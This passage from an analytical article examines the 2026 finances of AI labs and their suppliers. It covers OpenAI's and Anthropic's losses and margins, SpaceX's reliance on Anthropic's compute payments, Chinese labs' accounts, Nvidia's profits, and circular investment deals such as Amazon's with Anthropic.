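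OpenAI also plans to spend more relative to its sales than Anthropic does. 杨 reports that OpenAI told investors it had committed about $600 billion to AI infrastructure by 2030. Spread over the four and a half years from June 2026, that is $133 billion a year, or 3.3 times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's contracts through 2030 average about 1.5 times its own annualized third-quarter revenue each year.

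OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026, enough to cover its losses at the third quarter's adjusted rate for almost three years. But adjusted losses differ from cash spending, and payments for new data centers would use up the money faster.

### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported forecasts that Anthropic would break even in 2028 and OpenAI would become profitable in 2030. Anthropic's forecast looked much too cautious once the company made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

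Anthropic hasn't yet broken even over a full year, though. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $1.3 billion. If it earns $20 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter, it needs an operating margin of slightly more than 6% to finish the year without an operating loss, compared with the 8% it achieved in the second quarter.

Whether and when OpenAI breaks even depends mainly on how fast its revenue grows. If revenue kept growing by 49% a quarter and adjusted costs by 24%, as they did in the third quarter, OpenAI would break even on the adjusted measure in about a year, well ahead of its forecast, which has four more years to run. But revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter, and at that rate it would never catch up with costs growing by 24%.

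Anthropic's adjusted margin rose from −159% in the first half of 2025 to −13% in the first quarter of 2026, so OpenAI's third-quarter margin of −109% doesn't rule out a profit before 2030. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about eightfold over that period, from an average of $0.6 billion to $4.7 billion. OpenAI would need revenue of $80 billion a quarter to match that growth.

### SpaceX's profit and Anthropic's rent

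SpaceX reports the results of xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, in a segment that also includes the social network X, the coding tool Cursor and the computing capacity it rents to other companies. The segment's revenue nearly tripled in one quarter to $7.56 billion, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion.

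Most of that profit, $2.37 billion, came from SpaceX's connectivity business, which is mainly Starlink. That leaves about $0.4 billion for AI, rockets and everything else combined. The AI segment had lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. The segment's results have clearly improved, but not necessarily because of Grok sales.

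SpaceX earned 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one buyer, which its filings call "Customer B". Bloomberg identified the buyer as Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts this revenue at about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month, and finds that it fits the contract prices in both companies' filings.

Anthropic's rent was therefore about two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue. Advertising brought in another $538 million, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The remaining roughly $2 billion came from Grok, Cursor and all other cloud customers, including Google. Without Anthropic's payments but with the same costs, SpaceX would have made an operating loss of about $2.2 billion.

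The $5.03 billion is about the same as the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute, which it gave as one reason for its third-quarter loss. SpaceX probably supplied most of that capacity, since either company can end their agreements on short notice after the first few months. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) called the two companies "two sides of the same AI compute bill". Any premium Anthropic paid for short-term capacity was income for its suppliers.

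SpaceX told US regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. That is plausible while chips are scarce, but in a slump SpaceX might have to do both and earn much less.

The operating profit also reflects only part of what SpaceX spends on AI. The segment invested $16.4 billion in equipment and buildings during the quarter, more than twice its revenue. Companies spread such costs over the life of the equipment, so over five years, $16.4 billion becomes an expense of about $0.8 billion a quarter. If SpaceX invested at this rate for a year, the new equipment would add about $3.3 billion to its quarterly costs, more than the third-quarter operating profit. Its rental income would have to grow to keep the profit from falling.

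### Why Google's and Meta's AI results are hidden

Google develops Gemini, designs its own chips, rents them to Anthropic and others, and puts AI answers into Search. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports profits for its cloud business and for services such as Search and YouTube, but not separately for Gemini.

Even with full access to Google's books, an accountant would struggle to work out Gemini's profit, because it depends on what millions of people would have done without Gemini. Suppose a search with an AI answer costs Google an extra cent and appears beside an ad that earns five cents. The answer loses Google a cent if it would have sold the ad anyway, but makes four cents if the user would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

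Google also profits when Anthropic succeeds. It earns cloud revenue from Anthropic and owns roughly 14% of the company, according to Fortune (2026). A rise in that stake's value can increase Alphabet's net profit even if Gemini gains no customers.

Meta's accounts reveal even less. Meta uses AI to choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram, and the benefit appears as advertising revenue. Meta also records most of the cost of its AI research under the same apps. If an AI model raised ad sales by 5%, the accounts would show the increase but would not separate the model's contribution from that of a new video format or a stronger economy.

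Google's and Meta's overall profits therefore show that both companies can keep paying for AI research, but not whether frontier models make money.

### Two listed Chinese labs

Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and MiniMax are independent labs that had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The figures in their prospectuses are from 2025 and are tiny by American standards. MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months of that year was about $53 million, less than a third of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

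| | Zhipu, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | $53 million |
| Gross margin | 50% | 23% |
| Research spending | 1.59 billion yuan | $180 million |
| Research per unit of revenue | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan | $512 million |

Both labs earned more from customers than they spent serving them, but their research cost more than their revenue. OpenAI spent $1.47 on research per dollar of revenue in 2025. This suggests that size matters a great deal, because a lab has to pay for a competitive model whether it has a thousand customers or a million.

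Changes in the value of preferred shares also distort MiniMax's net loss. Without those changes and some other items, the company lost about $186 million, close to what it spent on research. These accounts resemble Anthropic's in 2024, when compute alone cost $6.30 per dollar of revenue. They can't show whether a Chinese lab could repeat Anthropic's growth, particularly since many Chinese labs give their models away and charge low prices for running them.

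### Do suppliers keep most of the profit?

The AI chipmaker Nvidia has by far the strongest results in the industry. It earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93% of the revenue came from data centers. In their latest quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI together lost about $14 billion from operations.

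Suppliers therefore do keep most of the profit for now, and Anthropic's accounts support this. The company spent about $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter and made an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, so its suppliers earned more from Claude than it did if they kept more than 25 cents of each dollar it paid them. Nvidia keeps 56 cents of each dollar of revenue after all costs and taxes. Google's and Amazon's profits on the chips Anthropic uses are harder to determine, but the suppliers' combined margin is probably above 25%.

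However, most of Nvidia's revenue comes from companies that are building data centers for future demand, rather than from what customers pay the labs today. Some of these companies are borrowing to build. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter, less than a quarter of Nvidia's sales.

Suppliers also carry different risks. Nvidia gets paid when it delivers a chip, but a company that buys the chip and rents it out waits years to recover its money and loses if rents fall. Analysts expect SpaceX's debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, Gerut reports. The research firm Gartner expects more than 80% of "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting AI chips, to lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes. If Gartner is right, many suppliers will not end up with the profit either.

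Nvidia's margin may also shrink. Google's and Amazon's chips give labs an alternative, and Anthropic has ordered chips from AMD as well. A lab that can move its work between several kinds of chips can bargain for a lower price, though this helps little when every supplier has sold out.

### When an investor is also the supplier

Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells it cloud computing, so the money it invests can come back as revenue. Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, Augment reports. Under the same agreement, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

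If Anthropic spends all of the $5 billion on Amazon cloud services that cost Amazon $3.25 billion to provide, Amazon reports $5 billion of revenue and $1.75 billion of operating profit. Amazon has its $5 billion back and owns more of Anthropic, but no outside customer has paid anything. If the new shares later become worthless, Amazon has to write off $5 billion. After first reporting a profit, it has lost $3.25 billion overall on this investment, which is the cost of the computing.

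Each rise in Anthropic's valuation adds to the value of Amazon's stake, which Fortune estimated in June at $135 billion to $160 billion. Amazon's strong cloud sales and its large investment gain both depend on Anthropic's success, though a shareholder might see them as separate good news.

But Amazon's past and possible future investments in Anthropic total $33 billion, at most a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend under the contract. Anthropic has to get the rest from its customers or other investors.

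OpenAI's ties to Microsoft were more circular in 2025. OpenAI paid Microsoft $4.1 billion more than it received from all its customers, so at least that much had to come from investors or reserves. Microsoft and the Japanese group SoftBank, both investors in OpenAI, were also customers and together paid it $1.17 billion, or 9% of its revenue.

In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In its Financial Stability Report, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank is concerned that this makes stress in one part of the financing network more likely to spread to the others.

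If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, its supplier Amazon could lose cloud revenue while its shares in Anthropic lost value. SpaceX, another supplier, could lose a third of its revenue just as its debts were growing. Lenders might then charge both companies more or refuse to lend to them, and other labs would find it harder to get new data centers.

Defenders of the industry reply that outside customers supply real revenue, which is largely true of Anthropic in 2026. Its customers have paid enough to cover the year's computing bill so far without its suppliers' investments, though the company still needed investors' money in 2025.

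The reply is much weaker for OpenAI, whose adjusted costs were still more than twice its revenue in the third quarter. It is also weaker for unfinished data centers. EconoTimes reports a Gartner estimate that data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 but will get at most $3.6 trillion in AI-linked revenue. Long-range forecasts have been poor in this industry, and Anthropic's sales have beaten most of them. Still, AI revenue would have to be more than double Gartner's highest figure to close the gap.

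Some outside revenue is also less secure than the rest. A startup that pays for Claude with its investors' money may disappear when funding runs out, while an insurer that uses Claude to shorten its paperwork can keep paying from the money it saves. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI. SpaceX doesn't disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses.
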